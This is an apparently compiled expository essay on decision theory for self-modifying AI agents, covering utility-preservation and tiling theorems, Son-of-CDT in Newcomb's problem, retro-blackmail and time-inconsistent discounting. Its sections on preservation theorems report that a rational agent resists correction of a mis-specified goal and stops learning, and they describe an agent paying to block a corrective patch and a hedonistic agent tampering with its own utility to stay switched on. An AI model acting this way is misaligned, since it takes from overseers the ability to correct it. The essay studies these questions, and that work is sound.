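| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent types the self-modification command, and its future self may then care only about staying switched on. The ignorant agent sees no difference between typing the command and not typing it, so it may ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent doesn't type the command, because its future self would play worse chess.

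It is debatable whether the hedonistic agent has abandoned its values. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) discuss a similar agent, which tampers with the memory unit that records its progress towards a goal. They think we were wrong about the goal, because the agent wanted a high number in the unit all along and progress was only a way to get it. We could likewise say that the chess agent always wanted its utility function to return high numbers, in which case its values survived the command.

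Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy acts as well by the *original* utility function as the first policy would have. The proof considers one handover at a time. Suppose today's policy is optimal but hands over to a successor that would act worse than the original policy after some observation. Because the agent gives every observation a positive probability, handing over to the original policy would have had a higher expected utility, which contradicts the assumption that today's policy is optimal.

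Hibbard (2012) had already proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an agent of this kind never changes its policy. His proof requires a constant discount factor, an environment that can neither read nor write the agent's program, and an agent that rewrites itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop the last requirement, so their agent may also rewrite itself when two options tie, for instance by adopting a faster program that makes the same choices.

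A tie also allows the agent to rewrite its utility function. If the theorem's conditions hold, a realistic S could replace a utility function that values money with a trivial one that rewards only the answers in its table. The successor would act as before, but someone reading its code would find a function that rewards certain answers and makes no reference to dollars. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own actions can lead to. If a chess agent always opens with the king's pawn, its successor might play absurdly in games that began some other way. Testing the successor in those games would reveal little about the original agent's values.

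*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists three assumptions behind the preservation result. The agent must evaluate future scenarios with a model of the world and its current utility function, it must be able to predict how a rewrite would affect its later policy, and its reward function must not itself favour rewriting. Common learning algorithms break these assumptions. Model-free learners learn which actions bring high reward without modelling the consequences, so they don't evaluate future scenarios. Q-learning values each action as if the agent would act optimally afterwards, so it ignores any harm a rewrite would do to later choices. A reward function that the agent learns may favour rewriting.

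The theorem also doesn't cover S in Newcomb's problem, because what S finds in the closed box depends on the program it chose in the evening. This violates both modification-independence and Hibbard's condition that the environment can't read the program.

Where the theorem applies, a realistic agent will resist correction if its designers wrote down the wrong utility function. If they intended the function to change as the agent learns what people want, the agent will prefer to become one that has stopped learning. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) partly addresses these problems by proving that designers can convert any goal that places no value on its own preservation into one that accepts updates.

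### What an agent would approve of in a successor

An agent is *reflectively consistent* if it would approve of building another agent that decides as it does. It is *reflectively stable* in some respect if it would build only agents that resemble it in that respect. Arbital's *Reflective stability* illustrates the difference with a *satisficer*, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility is high enough. Suppose a satisficer wants at least 100 paperclips. It will approve of another satisficer that it expects to make 100, so it is consistent. But it will also approve of a maximiser that it expects to make a million, so it is not stable. An observer who meets a paperclip maximiser therefore can't conclude that a maximiser built it. The change from satisficer to maximiser alters the decision procedure but keeps the preference for paperclips.

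Suppose an AI could have any of several utility functions and would keep whichever one it had. Arbital calls such a property a *reflectively consistent degree of freedom*. Self-improvement will not correct a badly chosen utility function. An AI that can't beat people at poker, or that crashes when it sees a dolphin, has a reason to fix the fault because it could interfere with almost any goal, but an AI that wants paperclips rather than human flourishing has no such reason to change what it wants.

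If every candidate utility function preserves itself, that is bad for designers but helps an observer, because the function the observer finds after a hundred rewrites is the one the AI started with. The inference fails if some candidates turn into others. Hedonistic agents are an extreme case, since they can all end up with the function that always returns 1, whatever they wanted at first.

Decision procedures can also be degrees of freedom. According to Arbital, both UDT and the procedure that a CDT agent would choose for its successor appear to be reflectively consistent, so an AI with either one may never switch to the other. Prior probabilities can be degrees of freedom too, because a Bayesian agent wants its copies to start from its own prior or an updated version of it. An AI that hands over resources to anyone who threatens a vast harm, however unlikely ("Pascal's mugging"), might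 therefore keep doing so even as it became far more capable.

In the comments under the entry, one reader argues that designers needn't settle all these properties in advance. They could build an AI that defers to the judgements people would make on reflection, and that would give up its interim decision theory if people endorsed another. Another commenter doubts that this removes the problem. A designer who had never heard of Pascal's mugging might train a system that predicts human judgements well in ordinary cases but badly in the mugger's case, which nobody would have known to test.

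### Small errors in a bounded agent

The preservation theorem requires an agent that always chooses optimally. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps the same model but relaxes this condition. Its *ε-optimiser* makes choices whose expected discounted utility is at most ε below the best available. An ε-optimiser that can't rewrite itself stays within ε of the best at every step, but one that can rewrite itself only has to be within ε on its first choice, which includes choosing a successor.

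Suppose the successor will lose δ utility from step t onwards. At step 1 the agent discounts this loss to γᵗ⁻¹ × δ, and it may accept the successor if the result is no more than ε. The loss at step t can therefore be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the possible loss is about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45, and it reaches the maximum of 10 by step 67. If γ is 0.99 and ε is the same, the possible loss takes more than 900 steps to reach its maximum.

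Other imperfections don't grow like this. If a perfect optimiser's utility function is wrong by at most ε per step, it can lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 with the same figures, whether or not it rewrites itself. If its beliefs are wrong by at most 0.01 in the probability of any event, it can lose at most about 1.65. The loss from using the wrong discount factor is also limited and does not grow over time. These agents choose successors that are best by their own slightly wrong standards, so they pass the error on without increasing it.

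Tětek and colleagues describe worst cases and don't claim that every ε-optimiser would decline this far. They also assume that the agent can rewrite itself without limit and that no human steps in to correct it.

It also isn't clear that the agent has lost anything it cares about. The total loss, discounted to step 1, is at most ε. If the agent cares less about later steps, its successors have served it almost perfectly. But if its designers added the discount only because the distant future was too hard to compute, they will see the same history as a decay of its values. The agent makes the same choices in both cases, so an observer has to decide whether the discount factor is part of its preferences or its decision procedure.

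More recent work describes other kinds of decline. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) reports that an agent's true score can fall when it uses a proxy for the objective to guide its self-improvement, even if its goals never change. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes work by Wang and colleagues on self-edits that raise utility but leave an agent less able to learn from later correction. Inspecting the first rewrite is not enough to rule out later problems. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same first successor and the same results on all the initial tests, yet only one can go on to improve at its tasks.

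### When others can read the utility function

Even a perfectly rational agent may give up its utility function on purpose. Miller and colleagues think this is likely only if the change leaves the agent better off by the standards of its old function, the agent cares how others treat it, and others can observe at least part of the function. The agent can't always do as well by keeping its old function and acting as though it had the new one, because others may respond to the function itself. In one of their examples, a villain with a brain scanner threatens to shoot his victim unless the victim's utility function changes, and a change in behaviour alone won't satisfy him.

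Bargaining provides less violent cases. Two agents must split $100, and both get nothing if they can't agree. If one visibly changes its utility function so that anything less than $80 is a disaster, the other will probably let it have $80. (If both make this change, neither gets anything.) The altered agent made the change to get more money, but an observer who offers it $79 and sees it refuse may conclude that it has little interest in money.

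A paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies could visibly modify itself to hate green paperclips. The enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would serve its original goal of having more paperclips. The successor's hatred would be real, but an observer who concluded that the original also disliked green paperclips would be wrong, because the original agent adopted the hatred to get more of them made.

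A series of such changes can reverse an agent's goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance and adopt a utility function that gives the two products equal weight. A powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens them with war unless they adopt its utility function. By their shared function, the extra thumbtacks are worth more than all the paperclips they would lose, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser now works against paperclips, although each change was an improvement by the function it had at the time. It could have prevented this by including in the first change a strong aversion to any later change that would be worse by its original function.

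Some of these changes to the utility function are necessary only because of how the agent makes decisions. Suppose Alice will treat an AI well if she expects it to keep a promise to reward her. After she has treated it well, an AI that reasons causally gains nothing by rewarding her, so Miller and colleagues suggest that the AI visibly give itself a strong dislike of breaking promises. An AI that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) would reward her without this change, provided she can predict its policy, because a policy of rewarding her leads her to treat it well. So if we see the AI keep its promise, we can't tell whether it changed its utility function or kept the old one and follows UDT. Miller and colleagues set aside the choice of decision theory, though they expect it to matter in cases such as blackmail.

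### Which properties persist in updateless agents

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when an agent's properties *tile*, meaning that an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. Earlier work on tiling dealt with agents that must prove their actions meet some standard. Löb's theorem was an obstacle to that work because it limits what a formal system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that this obstacle doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning, and Demski and colleagues build on that by studying agents that maximise expected utility.

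Their simplest theorem covers the version of UDT that chooses its whole policy at once. It assumes that a policy's expected utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any policy that includes a rewrite, another policy produces the same behaviour without one and so has the same expected utility. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. For instance, a UDT version of S takes one box without any edit, so, unlike a CDT version, it has no reason to pay for one.

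Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because a single calculation settles every action and leaves no later decision for the agent to trust. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called for tiling results in which an agent can trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do. The original version of UDT, which chooses one entry of the policy at a time, is more promising in this respect, but it can fail to coordinate with itself.

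For example, an agent presses a red or green button, forgets which one it pressed, learns that it is on its second turn, and presses again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing if the two presses differ. If it gives probability r to its first press having been red, pressing red now has an expected value of 5r dollars and pressing green 10 × (1 − r). Red therefore looks better whenever r is above two thirds, even though pressing green both times pays twice as much. The agent would have a reason to rewrite itself so that it chose both presses together, as a single policy.

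One of their theorems for this version of UDT assumes that such traps don't arise. In a more ambitious one, the agent knows that its later choices will come from UDT but not what they will be. This theorem requires that each rewrite change only one entry of the policy and not force further rewrites. The agent must also expect its separate choices to fit together, and it must rate its later choice at least as highly as it would if it knew what that choice was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

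Demski and colleagues present the theorems as preliminary sketches. An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) acts on commitments it would have made in advance, but a realistic agent that hasn't had time to think may start with almost arbitrary beliefs about the results of its own calculations. Commitments based on those beliefs could be bad. Demski and colleagues suggest some conditions that might solve this problem, but they haven't yet proved a tiling theorem for such an agent.

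All these preservation and tiling theorems use the agent's initial utility function as the standard for judging its successors. They assume that this function states what the agent wants and that its method of choosing is sound. The CDT agent with a $2,000 bonus for choosing only the closed box leaves $1,000 behind even when the prediction is no better than a coin toss. A realistic agent with this bonus would still refuse to delete it, because a successor without it would take both boxes and score lower by the present utility function. It would refuse whether the bonus reflected a genuine taste or had been added by a programmer to make CDT imitate EDT.

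## Working out what a causal decision theorist would turn itself into

The preservation theorems don't cover agents whose rewards depend on what others read in their code. S is such an agent in Newcomb's problem, so to find out what it would become, we have to apply its own decision theory to the choice of a program. When that theory is CDT, writers on LessWrong call the result "Son-of-CDT". Son-of-CDT forgoes some of the money available in certain games, and an observer could easily conclude that S had never wanted that money.

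### The program S would write

Suppose S follows CDT, wants money, and can rewrite itself as any program at a time T, say 7 a.m. on Monday. During the week, the new program will play Newcomb's game against several predictors, each right 99% of the time. The early predictors scanned S before T and predicted from its old code what program S would write and how that program would play. The late predictors scan the new program.

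A late predictor reads whatever S writes, so S has the usual causal reason to write a program that one-boxes. With an early predictor, nothing S does at T can change the scan, so S uses the same probability q that her closed box is full for every program it considers.

| Program S writes at T | Against a late predictor | Against an early predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes both | $11,000 | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
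| Always takes one | $990,000 | q × $1,000,000 |
| Takes one if the predictor is late, both if she is early | $990,000 | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

The last program does at least as well as any other in both columns, so S writes it. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the same pattern, in which the successor takes one box if the predictor examined the successor, and both boxes if she examined the CDT agent and worked out what it would produce.

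Early predictors can foresee all this. They will expect the new program to take both boxes, so q is 0.01 and the program gets $11,000 on average. With nine late predictors and one early one, the new program can expect $8,921,000 in total. S would have made $110,000 without the rewrite, and a TDT agent would have made $9,900,000.

In counterfactual mugging, S's choice also depends on when the predictor makes her prediction. If she will read the new program, S writes one that pays the $100 on heads, because paying has the higher average payoff. But if she made her prediction before T, a program that pays can only lose the $100, so S writes one that refuses. The comments under *Towards a New Decision Theory* include this case, with a programmer who reasons causally in place of S.

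### Whether the date matters

The successor can usually be summarised well enough as an agent that follows TDT about everything after 7 a.m. and CDT about everything before, but S doesn't care about the time itself when it writes the program.

For example, a predictor might copy S's code at 6:59 and run the copy at noon to see what S would write. She makes her prediction five hours after T, but she would have made the same one whatever S had written, so the successor takes both boxes. If she also checks her prediction against the program now running, and would change it if she found a one-boxer, the successor takes only one box. The successor also takes both boxes if the predictor is several light-hours away and fills the box at 8 a.m. from an old copy, because no signal from the rewrite can have reached her yet.

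When a causal decision theorist rewrites itself, how its successor treats a prediction depends on whether the prediction is an effect of the rewrite. According to Arbital, the successor acts as if it controls things that are logically correlated with its actions, but only if they are effects of its creation. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) give the general rule in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that, at any time t, CDT recommends becoming an agent that will always do what would have been best according to causal effects worked out from t.

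Sometimes S won't know which scan a predictor used. If the probability that she used the new program is r, taking one box gains r × $980,000 on average and costs $1,000, so it is worthwhile if r is above about 0.00102. S therefore takes both boxes only if it is almost certain that the prediction was independent of the rewrite. An observer who sees S take one box against an early predictor may have overestimated how much S knew about that predictor.

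### Whether the successor must have this form

One objection to this derivation is that a CDT agent chooses the successor program that will make the most money in the world it expects to face, rather than choosing a decision theory for its successor. If S expected to meet someone who pays only agents that pick the alphabetically first option, it would write a program that picks that option. If it expected no early predictors, a program that always takes one box would do just as well as the divided program and would be shorter.

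Even when S expects early predictors, telling them apart from late ones may cost more than it gains. Suppose the code to do so costs $5,000 and S expects three early games. Taking both boxes in those games would gain only $3,000, so S writes a program that always takes one box. An observer would see nothing odd about the successor and might wrongly conclude that no CDT agent had written it.

The derivation above also assumes that S is sure it is the real agent. If S thinks it may be an early predictor's simulation of the moment of writing, it can have a causal reason to write a program that takes one box even against that predictor. The same kind of uncertainty can give S a causal reason to take one box when it chooses between the boxes itself.

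So we should expect the divided program if rewards depend only on how the program would play, telling the scans apart takes few resources, and S is certain where it is. The objection shows that other successors are possible, but none of them would have S give up money to influence a prediction that it believes it can't affect.

### Retro-blackmail

This can be expensive. Soares and Fallenstein describe a wealthy AI and a researcher who can deploy a computer virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher is honest and good at predicting AI behavior, and deploys the virus only after becoming confident that the AI will pay.

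If the researcher will read the AI's new code, a CDT agent can easily avoid the blackmail by rewriting itself to refuse to pay, because the researcher will see this and not deploy the virus. In retro-blackmail, the researcher already has the AI's *original* code. The AI knows this and can still rewrite itself before the researcher decides, but the researcher has to work out from the original code whether the AI has done so.

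Let v be the probability that the researcher deploys the virus. A CDT agent takes v as fixed, since its rewrite can't change the researcher's copy. A program that pays loses v × $100 million on average, and one that refuses loses v × $150 million. The agent therefore stays willing to pay. The researcher can work this out, so they deploy the virus and the agent pays.

The agent would even spend money to stay this way. Suppose someone is about to install a patch that makes it refuse all such demands. If the agent is certain that the researcher's model of it avoids the patch, it expects the virus either way, and so expects to lose $150 million with the patch and $100 million without it. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it would pay $49 million to prevent the patch, which brings its total loss to $149 million. An agent that treats its own decision and the model's as the same decision accepts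 the patch and loses nothing.

Choosing a whole policy in advance doesn't solve the problem if the agent still evaluates policies by their causal effects. Soares and Fallenstein consider an updateless version of CDT that does this. It refuses to pay in ordinary blackmail, where the researcher responds to the agent's chosen policy, but still pays in retro-blackmail. They conclude that the agent must also account for the logical connection between its decision and the researcher's model of the agent, but say nobody has yet fully formalised how to do so.

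As in Newcomb's problem, an observer can ask what the agent wants without deciding whether it has made a mistake. Someone who saw the agent spend $49 million to remain open to blackmail might think it wanted the researcher to have the money. If so, the agent should also resist the patch when the researcher is going to read the new code. A CDT agent that wants money would accept the patch in that case, and would never pay more than $50 million to avoid being patched.

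A different blackmail case from Soares and Fallenstein can help the observer tell whether the agent follows EDT. A researcher knows whether the agent is about to face a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and can predict perfectly whether the agent would pay $100 million on receiving a certain letter. The researcher sends the letter only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. An EDT agent pays, because paying would be evidence that there is no scandal. A CDT agent refuses, because paying can't prevent a scandal.

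### The successor as a TDT agent with an odd preference

We can also describe Son-of-CDT as a TDT agent that, strangely, values a dollar less if an early scan determined whether the dollar would be there. Let w be the weight it gives such money, where 1 is the normal weight, and suppose an early predictor is perfect. Taking one box is then worth w × $1,000,000 to the agent and taking both is worth $1,000, so it takes both only if w is below 0.001.

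That weight works for one size of prize. If the closed box could hold $20,000,000, w would have to be below 0.00005. The successor takes both boxes however large the prize is, so only a weight of zero always works.

Giving zero weight to money fixed by early scans leads to a wrong prediction in other cases. Suppose the early scan also led the predictor to leave $1,000,000 in a glass case, which anyone can buy for $2,000. A TDT agent that places no value on such money will keep its $2,000. Son-of-CDT will buy the case, because S wanted money at T and had no reason to write a program that would turn down a profit of $998,000.

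To repair the description, we would have to say that the successor values money normally but prefers to treat early predictions as fixed when it decides. This fits every case, but only because it puts the causal rule into the preference, much as a bonus that makes a CDT agent imitate EDT everywhere has to contain the evidential calculation. We can explain the same choices much more simply by saying that the successor wants money and that a CDT agent wrote it at 7 a.m. on Monday.

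### The exchange in 2009

The argument under *Towards a New Decision Theory* was about whether to describe such agents in this way. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, began it by claiming that a wrong decision theory damages an AI's preferences. He pointed out that whenever an agent makes a mistake, we can reinterpret the mistake as what the agent prefers in that case. An AI with a faulty theory would therefore misread whatever preference its designers gave it. It would keep distorting that preference until the AI became reflectively consistent. The distortion would then stop, but the AI couldn't recover what had been lost. If the AI had taken control of everything by then, nobody else could restore the preference either.

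Yudkowsky replied that an AI running CDT would lose in Newcomb's problem and similar problems, and that "losing" was a far easier way to interpret its behaviour than "having different preferences over final outcomes". Nesov answered that the AI would immediately rewrite itself into one with a good decision theory and distorted preferences. He thought we could equally say that the new AI's decision theory had special cases, because the boundary between an algorithm and a preference is as arbitrary as the one between code and data.

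Yudkowsky thought the word "preference" fit a TDT AI better than a CDT AI. A TDT AI consistently acts to end up with a million dollars, so its preference can be stated briefly in terms of outcomes. A CDT AI gets the million in some cases and a thousand dollars in others. A "preference" that fit both results would have to specify how the AI reached each outcome, including its decision algorithm. He said that if we used the word that loosely, we could apply it to ripples in a pond.

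Nesov then proposed attributing the strange choices to the AI that CDT writes, which we can describe as a TDT AI with "crazy preferences". It might, for instance, prefer $1,000 in Newcomb problems set before midnight on October 15, 2060, and choose normally after that. He suggested defining the preference of *any* AI as the preference of the TDT AI it would eventually become. We could then extend the definition to systems that aren't AIs, including individual people and humanity.

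Yudkowsky considered this a step backward because it replaced a crazy decision theory and a simple preference with a sane decision theory and a complicated preference, and he asked what it accomplished. Nesov replied by asking how we should treat humans. People don't run any compact decision algorithm, and their actions are weak evidence of what they want, but anyone building an AI to serve them has to work out their preference somehow. A theory that could do this for humans should also apply to a badly designed AI, a petunia or the Sun.

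Yudkowsky was replying to this when he gave his warning about treating humans as sane maximisers with crazy preferences. Nesov said that he had meant something else. In his view, the preference follows from the CDT AI's algorithm without being part of it, just as the factorial of 72,734 follows from the code of a factorial function. For humanity, the relevant AI is the one we could write if the process of writing it were ideal by the standards of the resulting AI. He described this as a fixed point, not as a prediction of what people are likely to build, and admitted that he couldn't yet formalise it.

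Nesov also came to doubt that the successor in his own example would give crazy answers about the past. He thought it might just be indifferent to the past, because the rewrite had already erased that part of the preference. We couldn't tell the difference in Newcomb's game, because an agent that is indifferent to the contents of the closed box also takes both boxes. We could tell with the million dollars in the glass case, but there the derivation counts against his suggestion, because a CDT agent that still wants money at T loses by writing an indifferent program.

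Dai, who had written the post, proposed a third position, that an AI should act as its creator would have wanted by returning whatever the creator would have entered in a complete table of inputs and outputs. He conjectured that if the creator follows CDT, such an AI takes one box in Newcomb's problem and defects in a single prisoner's dilemma. He argued that a CDT agent that can turn itself into such an AI isn't losing, provided that nobody can distinguish it from a TDT agent before the dilemma. In the same world, it will do at least as well as a TDT agent. But he said a world full of such AIs would do worse than a world full of TDT agents, because the AIs would all defect against one another.

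Yudkowsky had the better description of the CDT AI. A desire for money combined with CDT predicts the choice in each game, the purchase of the glass case and the $49 million. But his description depends on attributing a decision theory to the AI, which he could do because the AI was defined as running CDT. Nobody has such a definition for humans, and Nesov's question about them went unanswered.

### Whether the definition gives a stable answer

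If we define S's preference by its successor, the preference depends on when S gets the chance to rewrite itself. Suppose S has an exact duplicate. S rewrites itself at 7 a.m. on Monday, and a predictor scans both agents at noon that day. The duplicate can't rewrite itself until 7 a.m. on Tuesday. When they play on Wednesday, S's successor takes one box and the duplicate's takes both. By Nesov's first definition, the duplicate hardly cares about a million dollars that S values in full. Yet on Sunday they had the same code and the same utility function, and the only difference between them since then has been when each could rewrite itself.

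Soares and Fallenstein show the same thing within a single agent, which is going to play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. If the agent can rewrite itself before the copy exists, under CDT it should become a cooperator, because the copy will inherit the change. If its first chance to rewrite itself comes afterwards, it should stay as it is and defect, because the rewrite won't affect the copy.

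They stress that the agent's preferences are the same both times, but its "optimization target" changes. This is their term for a preference combined with a method of working out what would happen if the agent acted differently. The term fits what Nesov's first definition picks out. That definition tells us what the successor will aim for, but it mixes what the original agent wanted with the causal facts at the time it wrote the successor.

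We might try to avoid this by always taking the earliest rewrite, at the moment the agent comes into existence. That would at least give S and its duplicate the same preference. But some predictors would have made their predictions even earlier, such as someone who had read the designers' plans, and the successor would still take both boxes against them. It is also unclear which moment this would be for a human.

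Another problem is that agents with different values can have the same successor. Suppose someone offers $1,000,000 to any program that irreversibly turns itself into a paperclip maximiser. S, which only wants to receive as many dollars as possible, may accept because it expects no better offer. An agent that wants a hospital built might also accept, if the money goes straight to the builders. Both would become paperclip maximisers, and the definition implies that both wanted paperclips all along. So agreement between successors is good evidence of shared values only if nothing outside the agents rewarded them for converging.

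The process may also not produce a TDT agent. Later in the same thread, Yudkowsky expected a wide variety of starting points to converge on TDT. Dai objected that an agent that always defects in a single prisoner's dilemma has no reason to adopt TDT unless others can verify the change. If they can't, they will treat the agent the same whether or not it changes, and changing could only lead it to give up the gain from defecting. Yudkowsky agreed that pure CDT agents don't become pure TDT agents. To apply Nesov's definition to them, we have to redescribe the program they write as TDT, which is the step that put a causal rule into the preference.

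Schwarz says that committing to one box effectively turns your future self into an automaton that carries out your plan without making any decision based on its own information and goals. If Son-of-CDT is like this, its play on Wednesday is evidence of what S wanted on Monday at 7 a.m., and Son-of-CDT may have no preferences of its own.

### Idealised rewriting

Nesov's later version uses the successor that an ideal process would produce, not the one that the agent would actually write. This avoids some of these problems, because an ideal process presumably wouldn't involve bribes or accidents of timing. But the process has to be ideal by the standards of the AI that comes out of it, and this condition is too easy to meet.

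An AI that wants human flourishing would approve of a process that led people to write it, but so would a paperclip maximiser or an AI with almost any other utility function that protects itself from change. Nesov excluded "wireheading", in which the process settles on an AI that satisfies itself by tampering with its own measure of success, but this removes only one kind of bad answer.

We need a condition that connects the result to the people who started the process. For S, we could require that its current utility function also approve of the result. This would rule out paperclips, but it assumes that we already know the function we were trying to identify. Nesov's comparison with a factorial has the same problem. The factorial of 72,734 follows from the code because the code specifies exactly what to compute, but nobody has specified what to compute for a human.

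Nesov offered the idea as a way to formalise a phrase already familiar on LessWrong, "if humans thought faster, were smarter, knew more, etc." The phrase recalls *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004), which describes the goal that a "Friendly" AI should have. Roughly, the AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, so far as their wishes agreed. Both proposals rely on what people would want after some improvement, rather than what they want now. Yudkowsky specifies some of the improvements in advance, whereas Nesov has the final AI judge whether the process was ideal.

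Naming the improvements gives us a fixed starting point, but the result may still depend on the agent's decision procedure. S already knows the rules of Newcomb's game, the sums and the predictor's accuracy. If it thought a thousand times faster, it would work out the same table and write the same program. More knowledge and speed would change the result only if they led S to give up CDT, and philosophers who know the arguments on both sides still disagree about whether it should. An extrapolation of S might therefore end with an agent that takes both boxes against early predictors, and someone would still have to decide whether that was part of what S wanted.

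For an agent like S, an observer can do better by working backwards. Suppose we meet a program that takes one box against some predictors and both against others. We can vary the time of the scan and see where its choice changes. We can then use stored scans to check whether it responds to causal dependence on the rewrite, and offer it the glass case to check whether it still values the money. If it passes, it most likely descends from an agent that wanted money and followed CDT. The test works even if the program has been rewritten many times since, because, according to Arbital, later successors all keep the same cutoff, which is the moment the CDT agent first wrote code. The hundredth program's choice therefore still changes at a scan time of 7 a.m. on that first Monday.

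## Recognising other preferences left over from old reasoning

The program that a causal decision theorist writes for itself still depends on when it was written. Other ways of reasoning can have similar lasting effects in *dynamically inconsistent* agents. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong wiki entry, calls an agent dynamically inconsistent if, given the chance to commit early, it would sometimes strictly prefer a different choice from the one it would make at the time. Such an agent has a reason to bind its successors, and they may keep acting on its old reasoning as if it were a preference of their own.

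### A discount curve fixed to one day

Economists often model people as *hyperbolic discounters*, who give a reward less weight the further off it is, with the weight falling steeply over the first few days and slowly after that. Suppose S gives a reward the weight 1/(1 + delay in days), and can have either 10 units of utility on day 10 or 15 units on day 11. On day 0, the smaller reward is worth 10/11 = 0.91 to S and the larger one 15/12 = 1.25, so S plans to wait. On day 10, the smaller reward is worth 10 and the larger one 15/2 = 7.5, so S takes the smaller one. The two are worth the same on day 9, and after that S prefers the smaller one, even though it has learned nothing new.

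Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, explained such reversals by separating two reasons for giving weight to a date. He might look forward to drinking champagne on 26 September because the date is near or because it is his birthday. Only the weight that comes from nearness changes as the date approaches. Strotz showed that if weights depend on delay, an agent will always confirm its earlier plans only if the weights fall at a constant rate, as in 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on.

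If S can rewrite itself on day 0, it can prevent the reversal by replacing the delays in its rule with calendar dates. Its successor will always give day 10 the weight 1/11 and day 11 the weight 1/12, so it waits for the 15. But if S cannot rewrite itself until day 10, it fixes the weights at 1 and 1/2, and that successor takes the 10. The first successor will wait the extra day for any reward more than 12/11 times as large as the earlier one, while the second requires a reward more than twice as large. S followed the same rule in both cases, but someone who inferred S's values from its successor would call S patient in the first case and impatient in the second.

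*A hypothesis concerning discounting*, a LessWrong post by abramdemski (2012), describes such a successor. The successor would discount less and less steeply over the rest of its life, because its discount curve starts at a fixed date and it would keep moving further along that curve. We can measure this by asking how much larger a reward must be to make the agent wait one more day.

| Agent | Asked on day 10 about days 10 and 11 | Asked on day 10 about days 40 and 41 | Asked on day 40 about days 40 and 41 |
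|---|---|---|---|
| S, unmodified | 100% | 3.2% | 100% |
| Successor built on day 0 | 9.1% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Successor built on day 10 | 100% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Agent whose weights halve daily | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On day 10, S and the successor it builds that day give the same answers, so an observer has to ask again later to tell them apart. An observer who knows the shape of the curve can also use the answers to work out when the rewrite happened. For example, a successor that wants 1/11 more on day 10 must have a curve that starts ten days earlier.

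Another sign is that the successor may care too much about the past. *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences*, also on LessWrong, considers an agent that discounts by 10% a year from a fixed date. After 70 years, the present has only about 0.1% of the weight of the first year. If the agent thinks there is a 0.1% chance that time travel is possible, its best option may be to look for a way back. Commenters replied that this depends on how much an hour of research would raise the chance of success, which could be almost nothing. But a hypothetical question would still reveal the same preference. On day 10, the successor built on day 0 would give up almost 11 units of utility now to have had one more on day 0.

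S's original curve might also have come from a belief. Suppose an offer has a constant daily risk of falling through, but S doesn't know how high it is. If S starts with an exponential distribution over possible rates, with a mean of one failure a day, the probability that an offer survives d days is exactly 1/(1 + d). An offer that still stands on day 10 is probably fairly safe, so S should think it has an 11/12 chance of surviving another day. Waiting is then worth 15 × 11/12 = 13.75 to S, compared with 10 for the smaller reward.

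On this account, an S that changes its mind on day 10 has ignored ten days of evidence. The successor built on day 0 avoids this mistake because its weights for the two days are in the same ratio of 11 to 12. But the successor holds that ratio as a preference, not a belief. If a bank guarantees both payments, an agent that discounted only because of the risk stops discounting. The successor still wants 9.1% more to wait, even though its maker never minded the wait itself.

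People can't rewrite themselves like this, but they can learn to plan consistently. Strotz supposed that most of us start with steep discounting of the near future and that parents and social pressure teach us to discount at a constant rate. This training changes some people's tastes but only the behaviour of others. The second group will still bind themselves when they can, for instance by joining a savings club with a poor rate of return, and will sometimes lapse into a binge or a spending spree. Someone whose tastes have changed has no need to bind herself, so binding suggests that the old tastes remain. Not binding oneself is weaker evidence that tastes have changed, because a person who is unsure what she will want or be able to do later also has a reason to keep her options open.

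### Selfishness after copying

A wish "that I get the money" is an *indexical preference*, because what it refers to depends on who has it. *Where do selfish values come from?* (Dai, 2011) considers two ways to design an agent with such preferences. The agent could value only its own perceptions, or it could start by caring about everyone and, with each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't made the same one. In both designs, what the agent cares about depends on where it finds itself, so it may disagree with its own earlier plans.

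In an example from the comments under Dai's post, someone is about to copy S and then let one of the copies choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, S regards both copies as its future self, so it wants the chooser to give the other copy 2 units. But a selfish chooser will take the 1 unit, since the other copy's pleasure is no longer its own. S therefore has a reason to rewrite itself beforehand so that each copy values the other's pleasure as much as its own.

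The result looks like altruism limited to copies made after the rewrite. Suppose someone duplicated S on Sunday, S rewrote itself on Monday morning, and someone copied it again that afternoon. When S rewrote itself, it counted the afternoon's copies as its future self and Sunday's duplicate as somebody else, so the afternoon's copies will make sacrifices for each other but not for the duplicate, even though all three have the same memories up to Sunday. If S had rewritten itself on Saturday, all three would make sacrifices for one another. An observer can find the boundary by offering the same trade with copies from different dates. A general altruist would treat all the copies alike and would also give to strangers.

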